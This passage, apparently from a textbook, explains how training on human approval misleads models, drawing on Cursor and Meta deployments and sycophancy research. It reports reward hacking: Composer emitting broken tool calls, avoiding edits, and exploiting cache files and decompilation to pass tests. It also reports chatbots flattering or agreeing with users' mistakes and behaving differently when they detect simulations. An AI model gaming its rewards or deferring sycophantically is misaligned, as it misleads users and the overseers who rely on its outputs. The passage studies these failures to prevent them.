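Some people vote without reading the answers. Huang and colleagues counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers, and they also filtered out other noisy votes. They discarded nearly a quarter of the first-round votes, keeping 1,291 of 1,685. The remaining voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks in which one answer was off-topic. But finding a false statement in a fluent answer may take expertise that spotting an off-topic one does not.

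In *Style Over Substance* (2025), answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Having evaluators score accuracy separately from other qualities helped AI judges but made no significant difference to crowdworkers, perhaps because asking people about accuracy doesn't give them the knowledge to assess it. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that medical answers that win comparisons tend to be longer and do worse on criteria critical to patients' safety. Training on judgments like these can also make errors harder to spot.

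### Choice blindness

Even when people have read both answers, they may not hold their preference firmly. In a 2005 psychology experiment, researchers asked people to choose between photographs of faces, secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other one, and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, a failure psychologists call choice blindness, and many explained in detail why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

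Wu (2026) repeated the trick with preference data in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After half of the choices, Wu showed participants their chosen answer alone on a new page and asked them to justify it in writing. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the answer they had just rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

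Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people reported none. One participant had chosen a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then swapped in the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

The written reasons suggest that fewer than 91% had really lost track of their choice. Forty-two of the reasons drew on the swapped answer, as in the Lucifer example. Another 69 fitted the answer the person had originally chosen, so those participants probably remembered their choice and paid little attention to the page. The other 71 were too vague to classify. The swap was also hard to catch because the page did not show the two answers together.

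Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This is a more direct sign of unreliability than the 91%, which is not an error rate for preference data because Wu swapped the answers only after people had clicked.

In a separate experiment, Wu randomly reversed between 0% and 50% of the verdicts in the dataset's 160,800 comparisons, then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the results. Reversing 10% of the verdicts lowered the smaller model's accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. For the smaller model, it halved when about 16% of the verdicts were reversed, and for the larger one, when about 33% were. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore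 fail to notice that many labels are wrong.

The gap between scores shrinks partly because the Bradley–Terry formula gives closer scores when verdicts are less consistent, and the ranking of answers can stay the same. Which labels are wrong matters more. When Wu reversed the 30% of comparisons with the closest scores, the signal almost disappeared, but reversing the 30% with the clearest winners left it largely intact. This is worrying because evaluators are probably least reliable on close calls.

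Wu also used the corrupted reward models for best-of-N selection from up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and judged the picks with a model trained on the original labels. With half the labels reversed, the data contained no information about preferences, and the picks were no better than random ones. The corrupted model's scores for its picks still rose with N, because the highest score in a larger set is higher on average. It also tended to score longer answers higher, so a reward model that has learned nothing about preferences may still favour them.

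Replacing people with AI judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the answer they had actually rejected. Nine accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, but some relied on rereading their earlier reasons. When Wu left out those reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%.

Developers often collect only one verdict per pair of answers, so they cannot tell a firm preference from an arbitrary one. Wu suggests asking evaluators how confident they are and checking whether their choices are consistent. Repeating a comparison exposes hesitation, but not a mistake that the same person makes every time.

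### Random and systematic error

Random errors tend to cancel out over many verdicts, but systematic errors point the same way, so further verdicts reinforce them.

Suppose one evaluator in five tests both fixes to the bookkeeper's program and picks the correct one. The other four can't tell which is right. If they choose at random, the correct fix wins 20% + 40% = 60% of all verdicts. If the smoother explanation of the wrong fix sways them, so that only 30% pick the correct one, the correct fix wins 20% + 24% = 44%. The table gives the probability that a majority prefers the wrong fix.

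| Number of verdicts | Others click at random | Others favour the smoother explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 56% |
| 11 | 25% | 66% |
| 101 | 2% | 89% |
| 1,001 | almost 0% | over 99.9% |

With enough data, a reward model would score the correct fix 0.41 points higher in the first case and the wrong fix 0.24 points higher in the second. In the second case, the correct fix would score higher if three in ten evaluators tested the programs instead of two.

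Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a fix for each kind of error. In September 2025 the site began removing votes from people who seemed to vote arbitrarily. In May 2026 it reported that, in a new type of comparison, voters favoured the answer on the left and also favoured models from the company whose model they had just been using. It added a term for each bias to its ranking formula. Arena could be confident that the preference for the left was a bias, because an answer's position doesn't affect its quality. Length is harder to correct for, because a longer answer is sometimes better.

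Even a small systematic error can matter. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight preference for length in the data. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that biasing less than 1% of the data created a significant formatting bias.

### When approval is the best evidence

The reader's reaction is much of the point of a joke, a birthday message or the tone of a difficult email. In the Manning edition of his textbook, Lambert calls style a "never-ending source of human value". He notes that people attribute the high Chatbot Arena scores of Meta's Llama 3 models to their more fun personality, and argues that making a model more fun is a real benefit. A developer who treated every preference for style as an error would remove something users want.

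The same is true of length. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that made reward models less sensitive to it. Both made the models worse at predicting people's preferences, and they more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

Benchmarks also miss some of what people value. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, the chatbot with the best score on a mathematics competition came eighth out of ten in the human vote. This suggests that the score is a poor guide to how useful people find a general assistant, though it isn't evidence that the chatbot is bad at mathematics.

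Replacing people's overall impression with written criteria has its own risks, because annotators then look for what whoever wrote the criteria thought to include. Yang and colleagues had lawyers score documents against detailed checklists written by legal experts. The better document scored higher 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. When lawyers instead chose the document they preferred, they picked the better one 66.9% of the time, and a typical judgment took 1.9 minutes instead of 4.7. The two documents scored the same on about three-quarters of the item-by-item comparisons, so the checklists often didn't capture the difference in quality.

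Length accounts for part of this advantage. The researchers estimate that lawyers choosing between documents of balanced length would pick the better one about 57% of the time, not far above the checklists' 54.2%. A developer could still use the checklists to find which legal point a document had missed, which isn't possible from a preference alone.

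## Approval loops in deployed products

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers recruited the people who gave the verdicts. Two companies have also described what happened when they trained models on their own users' behaviour. Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI models, and Meta runs chatbots on WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger. Their accounts cover four approval loops, with results from live users for each. Company staff wrote these accounts, so outsiders know only about the failures the companies chose to report.

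### Cursor Tab and the value of silence

Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain point out that the code sometimes contains too little information for any model to predict the next edit. In those cases the model should show nothing.

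GitHub's Copilot, a rival to Cursor, used a separate filter to decide when to show a suggestion. Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that the filter calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor's team wanted the model that wrote the suggestions to learn when not to make one, so they made the reward depend on that choice.

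In the team's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and silence earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when p is above 25%. At 40%, showing the suggestion earns 0.15 on average, and at 10% it loses 0.15, so showing nothing is better. For any other threshold t, the developer can set the reward to 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. A threshold of 25% means one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's size and the option of jumping to another place in the code.

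Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method, which adjusts it according to this average over many actions:

average of (reward × the direction that makes the action more likely)

Silence has a reward of zero, so it adds nothing to the average. It becomes more likely indirectly, because training makes rejected suggestions less likely and the probability they lose goes to the alternatives, including silence. The calculation also assumes that the actions come from the current model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can take the next training step, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

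The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before. Most of the benefit came from having fewer bad suggestions to ignore.

This reward doesn't depend on whether the accepted code works. A wrong suggestion that 60% of programmers would accept earns 0.35 on average, while a correct but unfamiliar one that only 20% would accept loses 0.05, so training favours showing the first and hiding the second. GitHub tracks the number of characters that users accept and then keep, which is closer to measuring correctness because programmers delete code when they see that it fails. The number still includes code with faults they haven't found. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 20% increase in this number and a 12% higher acceptance rate with a new Copilot model.

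Cursor reports no harmful side effects from training Tab this way, but the design carries a risk. Tab gets feedback only when it makes a suggestion. If training makes it almost never suggest anything in some situation, it gets almost no feedback there and can't learn that people would now welcome a suggestion.

### Cursor Composer's unintended ways out

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, a model that works through a task in many steps by reading files, editing code and running commands. Cursor first trains it in simulated coding environments. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the reward in this stage depends on whether the code is correct, how concise it is and whether it follows good engineering practice. Users are much harder to simulate than computers, so Cursor adds a stage of training on real use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe this stage in *Improving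 Composer through real-time RL*.

In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's sessions with the current model and turns their responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model, tests it and releases the new version if the tests show no significant decline. Each cycle takes about five hours, so users may get several new versions in a day.

Cursor has not published the reward. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast interview, research lead Federico Cassano says the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" with an output. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two measures of quality that Cursor uses when it tests changes to the software around its models. One is the share of the agent's code still in the user's codebase after a fixed time. For the other, a language model reads the user's next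 message. If the user moves on to another feature, the agent probably did its job, and if the user pastes in an error message, it probably didn't.

Verdicts from real use carry less information than those from simulations. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, so the developer can see whether an attempt was worse than usual for that task. A real user's request produces only one attempt, and if it fails, the task may have been hard. The updates therefore need very large batches of data. The model also has to be good before this stage starts, because people won't use a bad one, and without users it gets no feedback.

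Cursor compared the results in an A/B test, which assigns users to different versions at random. For Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The first two changes are small, and Cursor gave no margins of error. A faster agent might also please people even if its code were no better.

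The loop also produced two cases of reward hacking, in which a model gains reward through behaviour that doesn't serve the reward's purpose. In the first, Cursor discarded examples where Composer emitted a broken tool call, such as a malformed instruction to read a file. Composer then started to emit broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" how to avoid penalties by making broken tool calls, but training can produce this behavior without any such insight. Suppose that on a hard task the model makes a proper attempt 90% of the time and a broken tool call 10% of the time. Each failed attempt makes proper attempts less likely, while broken calls are left out of the training data and so never penalized, which makes their share grow. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples.

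In the second case, part of the reward came from Composer's edits. If it asked a clarifying question instead, there was no edit to penalise. Asking is often right, but Composer began to ask questions in place of risky edits, and nothing in the reward reversed the trend. Cursor's staff noticed through monitoring that the model was editing less and less, and they changed the reward to stabilise its behaviour. They have not said what they changed.

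Like Tab's silence, both faults let the model avoid a penalty by not attempting the task. Cursor chose the value of silence for Tab and the point at which silence should stop being the better choice. For Composer, the value of not attempting a task was an accidental result of how Cursor filtered data and assigned credit for edits.

Unlike Tab's reward, Composer's training includes checks on correctness. Simulated training rewards correctness directly, and before each release Cursor runs the new version on CursorBench, a set of tasks drawn from its engineers' work. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on it, compared with 44.2% for Composer 1.5. But a check before release can miss a slow decline. A five-hour cycle allows 33 releases in a week, and if each were 0.1 percentage points worse than the last, the loss would exceed three points. Cursor would probably miss this decline if it compared each version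 only with its predecessor, but a comparison with a fixed older version would reveal it.

Signals from real use are weaker evidence of correctness. An error message pasted into the chat is good evidence that something failed, but the bookkeeper whose repaired program silently skips invoices has no error message to paste. She keeps the code and moves on to her next task, which would count as success on both of Cursor's measures.

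### Hearts for Meta's chatbot

Users of Meta's general chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a message to mark it with a heart, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on these reactions in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They chose hearts because, of the signals they compared, hearts had the strongest positive correlation with whether new users were still active in their second week. This doesn't show that more hearts make people come back, since people who already like a chatbot may both leave hearts and return.

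The team trained a reward model to predict whether a message would receive a heart, using a million examples, 10% of which had one. Given one message with a heart and one without, the model scored the first higher about 85% of the time. The team also tested it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained directly on hearts. The model's average score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. However, it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and the researchers concluded that it would probably be useful only for tone and style.

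They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 chatbot. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both based on expert annotators' judgements. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
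| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 18.7%) and by 28% with the higher one (18.7% to 37.4%), so the smaller gain is uncertain. The true intervals are probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may send many.

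Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but only differences between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful. A drop of 0.25 points means the helpfulness model predicts that annotators would prefer the original version about 56% of the time. This loss is modest, but it is averaged over all the test prompts, whereas the extra hearts appeared on fewer than three messages in ten thousand.

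The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Answers did not get longer, probably because the team had made sure length had little effect on the reward model's scores. The largest gains in hearts came in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat, where warmth may be much of what people want.

The chatbot also began saying goodbye to users who weren't leaving. In one example, it answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat and wishing the user a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish several times, the version with the highest weight on hearts said "Bye!" each time. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

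People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The reward model learned this association, but a farewell in the middle of a conversation annoys people and doesn't make the conversation pleasant. The extra farewells can also explain little of the increase in hearts. Even if each "bye" doubled a message's chance of a heart, raising the share of messages containing one from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total number of hearts.

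Han and colleagues limited the problem by choosing the lower weight, which still increased farewells but did not produce the repeated ones. They suggest it would be better to reward predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, so that the model is rewarded for a farewell only where it fits.

They also recommend checking factual accuracy separately before releasing a model, but their comparison of the three versions covers only helpfulness, safety, needless refusals and hearts. The helpfulness score comes from annotators' preferences, so it is another measure of approval. The experiment therefore can't show whether the more popular versions gave more wrong answers.

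### CharacterFlywheel and its twelfth version

Meta also lets people create AI characters and chat with them for entertainment and company. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it. The goal was engagement, and the team measured its breadth by how regularly people used the characters during a test week and its depth by the amount of use among people who used them at all.

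The main approval signal came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. To stop the reward model from learning superficial patterns, the team filtered the comparisons for differences in length and emoji count. They used the reward model to select good replies as training examples, and later to score new replies during reinforcement learning. Each version then went through a week-long A/B test with real users.

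Seven of the eight deployed versions raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Some of the improvement came from new features. Letting the characters generate images on request raised breadth by 1.7% on its own. The model also got better at staying in character. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of test replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%.

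Version 12 was the exception. The team's reward model rated its replies higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, compared with the usual 50% to 65% for successful versions. With real users, however, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth rose by only 0.05%. The fall in depth is unlikely to be the harmless result of attracting more casual users, because breadth hardly changed. The product, which had millions of users, showed the same pattern of over-optimisation as the laboratory curves.

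The problem also showed up in conversations from Meta's internal testing, where the win rate was only 43.7%, meaning the reward model more often scored the previous version higher. A real improvement should have appeared in both sets of conversations. Emoji use had also risen sharply in versions 11 and 12, and the team thought the result looked formulaic.

In response, the team decided that a new version's win rate over its predecessor, as judged by the reward model, should stay below 65%, with 60% as the target. The team now treats a higher rate as a warning. It also watches for large differences between the win rates on user and internal conversations.

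The ceiling limits how far the model moves before new comparisons are collected, but not how far it moves in total. If five versions in a row each beat the last 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that the fifth beats the starting version about 88% of the time. Collecting new comparisons between steps provides the protection. Nie and colleagues found that their reward models went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted 72.5% of the choices in its latest batch of recorded conversations, but only 57.2% of those in the October batch. For live chats with annotators, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is about chance.

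Recent prompts helped too. The team trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from earlier versions. The model trained on recent prompts produced 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than the other.

Versions 13 to 15 stayed under the ceiling, and engagement rose again. This is weak evidence that 65% is the right limit, because the rule is based on a single clear failure. The team also changed the annotators' instructions and the training data mix to reduce emojis, so the ceiling may not fully explain the increase.

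The reward model also favoured English replies even when users wrote in Hindi. The team collected extra comparisons to reverse this, and these, together with new training examples, reduced the failure rate on a difficult test set from 75% to 1.5%. Nie and colleagues call the process "self-correcting", but the corrections came from people who were tracking the relevant number and decided to act on it, so a fault that nobody tracked could have continued.

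Another experiment suggests that some habits can spread even when they are hidden from the reward model. The researchers removed all emojis from replies before scoring them, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the increase to the conversation history, because a model tends to copy the style of earlier messages. The reward model may also have given higher scores to excited wording that often comes with emojis, so the experiment doesn't prove that the history was the only cause.

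The team also measured correctness with standard tests, although it was not the goal. Version 7 scored lower than the Llama model it started from, dropping from 68.0% to 50.5% on a set of hard mathematics problems and from 86.0% to 66.6% on one of two programming tests. General knowledge fell less, from 83.6% to 79.5%. Training on social chat may have weakened these skills whether or not approval was involved. The losses may matter little for a character meant to entertain, but people also ask such characters for facts and advice, and a rise in engagement would not show that the answers had got worse.

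### Four problems with clicks

Han and colleagues had used hearts directly as a reward. Nie and colleagues, at the same company, decided not to use clicks this way. They built models to predict several user signals, including whether someone would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. Those two signals agreed well with the annotators' preferences when the team compared whole versions of the chatbot. But the signals had four faults as rewards for individual replies.

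Users often give feedback late. A user who gets a useful clarifying question tends to answer it without clicking anything, and gives a thumbs-up only to the final answer. A model trained on these ratings therefore learns to give long answers rather than ask questions. Composer had the opposite problem because its reward favored questions too strongly. Whether a loop produces too many questions or too few can depend on which message is rewarded.

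Clicks also cluster at the end of conversations, where people exchange thanks and good wishes, so the hearts led to needless farewells. Nie and colleagues link this to the flattery that OpenAI had to remove from GPT-4o.

The third fault is that people click at different rates depending on what they are doing. Suppose users approve 3% of replies in romantic role-play and 1% of generated images. A reward model can then predict clicks fairly well just by recognising the activity, without learning what makes a reply good. The policy might get higher reward by steering conversations towards romantic role-play, although Nie and colleagues do not report that it did.

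A user's click may reflect the whole conversation so far rather than just the latest reply. Someone who has enjoyed ten replies may approve a mediocre eleventh, and the reward model then learns to score replies by signs that the user is happy instead of by their quality.

Collecting more clicks would not remove these errors, because they are systematic. Direct comparisons avoid most of them, since both replies answer the same message at the same point in a conversation. The team therefore kept annotators' comparisons as the main reward and used predicted clicks only as an extra score when choosing training examples. This way, the predicted clicks can help select among replies the model has already written, but reinforcement learning can't keep pushing the model to produce more of whatever attracts clicks.

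### Do users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model learns from real users, but is also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users need their code to work, so each hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

Version 12 of CharacterFlywheel supports this. The reward model rated it unusually highly, but real users engaged with it less during a week of use. Cassano gives another reason to value real use: models sometimes detect a simulated environment and behave differently in it, for example by trying tricks that earn more reward. Training on real sessions removes the difference between the training environment and real use. It is also quick, since Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit.

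Cursor's own examples fit the argument less well. Staff discovered the excess of clarifying questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code. Users may have been irritated, but the reward built from their responses had encouraged the questions. Monitoring also works in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes exercises in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature and automated tests graded the result. In one case the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct another program's interface. Cursor found both tricks with automated monitoring tools, without users.

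A complaint doesn't show what caused the fault. In *Extreme fluctuations in Composer 2 performance* (2026), a thread on Cursor's forum, a user complained that the model went in circles and patched over bugs instead of fixing them. The user suspected the updates released every five hours but admitted not knowing. Cursor's staff would have needed their own records to find out whether an update, an unusually hard task or chance was responsible.

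Jackson and colleagues' argument depends on the reward truly capturing what users want. The chatbot trained on hearts shows what can happen when it doesn't. Its needless goodbyes were obvious to anyone who read the conversations, yet the number of hearts rose by 28%. The few people who left hearts were responding to the warmer tone, and most of the others gave no feedback. The researchers found the problem by reading conversations and counting words.

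Real users are therefore most useful for exposing faults that they notice soon and that change the behaviour the company records. A crash meets both conditions, since the bookkeeper would complain within minutes. If she finds the missing invoices only three months later, a loop with a five-hour cycle could have gone through more than 400 versions by then, with her approval of the faulty program still counted as a success.

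## Why approval rewards agreement and flattery

The bookkeeper approved a faulty program because she couldn't see the fault. People also approve answers because those answers agree with them. Suppose she writes that the new total looks about right. The chatbot could find the missing invoices by checking her file, but it praises her eye for figures instead. This reply is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

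### Courtesy, honest agreement and ignorance

A chatbot can sympathise with the bookkeeper about her long evening with the accounts and still tell her that the total is wrong. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate empathic support from endorsement, which means accepting the user's claim or plan. They count only unjustified endorsement as sycophancy, so agreeing with the bookkeeper when she is right doesn't qualify. A chatbot that doesn't know how the program treats commas is ignorant rather than sycophantic, because it will give her a wrong answer whatever she thinks.

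Researchers usually distinguish sycophancy from ignorance by varying the user's stated opinion while keeping the facts the same. If a model answers a neutral question correctly but gets it wrong once the user hints at a wrong answer, the error comes from deferring to the user rather than from ignorance.

A chatbot can reasonably move some way towards a user's view, because an opinion is sometimes evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a definition by Atwell and colleagues under which a model is sycophantic if it moves further towards the user's belief than rational inference would take it. Suppose a chatbot is 90% sure of an answer, and users object to 60% of its wrong answers and 40% of its right ones. An objection should then lower its confidence to about 86%, so a chatbot that apologises and switches to the user's answer has moved much too far.

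Often there is no fact to check an answer against. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "social sycophancy" for excessive affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you", the chatbot contradicts the user but still flatters them.

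### What predicted approval in 2023

Much of the research on how approval leads to sycophancy builds on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

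To see whether people's preferences could explain this, the team took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The team then fitted a formula much like Bradley–Terry, with a weighted sum of these features in place of the score. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

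Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of approval, though not always the best. Its effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also raised the chance of approval, so when it conflicted with the user's beliefs, training on the data could push a model either way.

The team then collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. The sycophantic answer usually lost to a correction that explained the user's mistake, but it won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The comparison favoured sycophancy because the researchers had used another reward model to select each sycophantic answer from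 4,096 attempts.

Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging answers to somebody else's message, so any flattery wasn't aimed at them. Their errors show how hard it can be to recognise a false argument, but are little evidence of how people react when a chatbot corrects their own mistakes.

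Optimizing more strongly for approval had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two kinds of sycophancy decreased. During reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user and to repeat the user's mistakes. The reward model picked more truthful answers when the researchers put a request for truthfulness at the start of the conversation, so it could partly distinguish truthful answers from sycophantic ones.

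### When training amplifies agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) predicts which way training will shift a model's behaviour. It starts from the earlier formula for the ideal policy, where λ is the optimisation pressure and Z is the average of e^(λ × score) over the starting model's outputs.

A trait's new frequency is therefore the starting model's average of trait × e^(λ × score), divided by Z. Subtracting the old frequency gives

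change in frequency = covariance of the trait with e^(λ × score) ÷ Z

The covariance is positive if outputs with the trait tend to get larger multipliers than outputs without it. Z is always positive, so training makes a trait more common exactly when this covariance, measured on the starting model, is positive. This holds for any trait, including good ones.

For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the formula becomes

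change = p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) ÷ Z

where p is the starting frequency, M₁ is the average multiplier of answers with the trait, and M₀ is the average multiplier of the others.

Suppose a user states a false belief, the starting model agrees 20% of the time, and agreeing answers score 0.5 points more than corrections. At λ = 1, if M₀ is 1, then M₁ is 1.65 and Z is 1.13. Agreement rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.65 ÷ 1.13, or about 9 percentage points, to 29%. At λ = 4, it rises to 65%.

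When the pressure is weak, e^(λ × score) is close to 1 + λ × score, and the formula simplifies to

change ≈ λ × p × (1 − p) × gap in mean score

In the example, this comes to 8 percentage points for each unit of λ. The table compares the estimate with the exact result and also includes a model that starts out agreeing only 1% of the time.

| Pressure λ | Agreement, starting at 20% | Weak-pressure estimate | Agreement, starting at 1% |
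|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 29% | 28% | 2% |
| 2 | 40% | 36% | 3% |
| 4 | 65% | 52% | 7% |
| 8 | 93% | 84% | 36% |

Training has little agreement to amplify at first if a model almost never agrees with false claims. Shapira and colleagues note that the factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero when a model is confident in the correct answer regardless of the user's opinion.

The gap in mean score between corrections and agreeing answers can be a poor guide to the effect of strong training. Suppose that corrections always score 1 and that agreeing answers score 0, except for one in a hundred that is charming enough to score 5. Corrections have a much higher average, and light training reduces agreement from 20% to 14% at λ = 0.5. But the charming answers gain probability fastest, so agreement then rises to 19% at λ = 1 and 88% at λ = 2. A developer who measured sycophancy only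 after light training would wrongly expect more training to reduce it further.

Best-of-N follows a similar rule. If u is again an answer's rank by score, from 0 to 1, and there are no ties, then

change in frequency = N × covariance of the trait with u^(N−1)

Best-of-N sampling selects the highest-scoring of N answers, however small its lead. If every agreeing answer scores even slightly higher than every correction, a correction is selected only when all N answers are corrections. If 20% of answers agree before selection, best-of-4 selects an agreeing answer 59% of the time and best-of-16 does so 97% of the time.

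### From the evaluators' bias to the score

Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in mean score between agreeing answers and corrections to the human comparisons that produce the scores. For every pair of one agreeing answer and one correction, they consider the log-odds that evaluators choose the agreeing one. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the evaluators' preferences exactly, the average of these log-odds equals the gap. If it fits only roughly, the average guarantees a positive gap only when it exceeds an error term.

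A reward model would learn the example's gap of 0.5 from evaluators who pick the agreeing answer 62% of the time. A much weaker preference can also have a large effect. If agreement raises an answer's chance of approval from 50% to 56%, about the largest effect of any feature in Sharma and colleagues' data, the gap is 0.24. At λ = 4, that would still raise agreement from 20% to 40%.

Evaluators can choose agreement over correction most of the time even when agreeing answers have a lower mean score, because a rare but lopsided loss counts for a lot in log-odds. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 62% of the time, while the tenth gives dangerous advice and wins only once in 200 comparisons. Evaluators then choose agreement 56% of the time overall, but the mean score of agreeing answers is slightly below that of corrections. This lower mean protects users only when training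 pressure is very weak. By λ = 1, training has almost eliminated the dangerous answers and made the other agreeing ones more common, and agreement has risen to 27%.

The bias favours whatever the user believes. A reward model can learn it from people on both sides of a political question, so collecting equal numbers of prompts from each side doesn't cancel it out.

Evaluators might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but haven't tested it. The possibility matters for deployed products because a thumbs-up usually comes from the person who asked the question, whereas a paid annotator often judges replies to someone else.

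### What the experiments found, and a possible correction

To test how often real reward models score agreement above correction, the team took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken belief or a user's unjustified challenge to a correct answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored the answers with public reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Agreement had the higher mean score on about 30% to 40% of prompts, and the share was similar for larger and smaller reward models.

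As predicted, drawing more answers in best-of-N made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and rarer on the others. This test was fairly easy to pass, because the predictions came from the same reward model that selected the answers, although the answers came from different models. The 30% to 40% figure is also uncertain, because the instruction to support the user may have produced warmer or more assertive answers, and the team did not control for tone or length.

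Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. On prompts where the user is wrong, the developer subtracts a penalty from the score of every agreeing answer:

penalty = log(M₁ ÷ M₀) ÷ λ, or zero if that is negative

In the worked example, a penalty of 0.5 cancels the advantage of agreement and keeps agreement at 20%. Among all policies that don't increase agreement, the resulting policy has the smallest KL divergence from the one ordinary training would have produced. It keeps the relative probabilities that ordinary training would have given to different corrections, so the model keeps whatever it learned about writing a clear correction.

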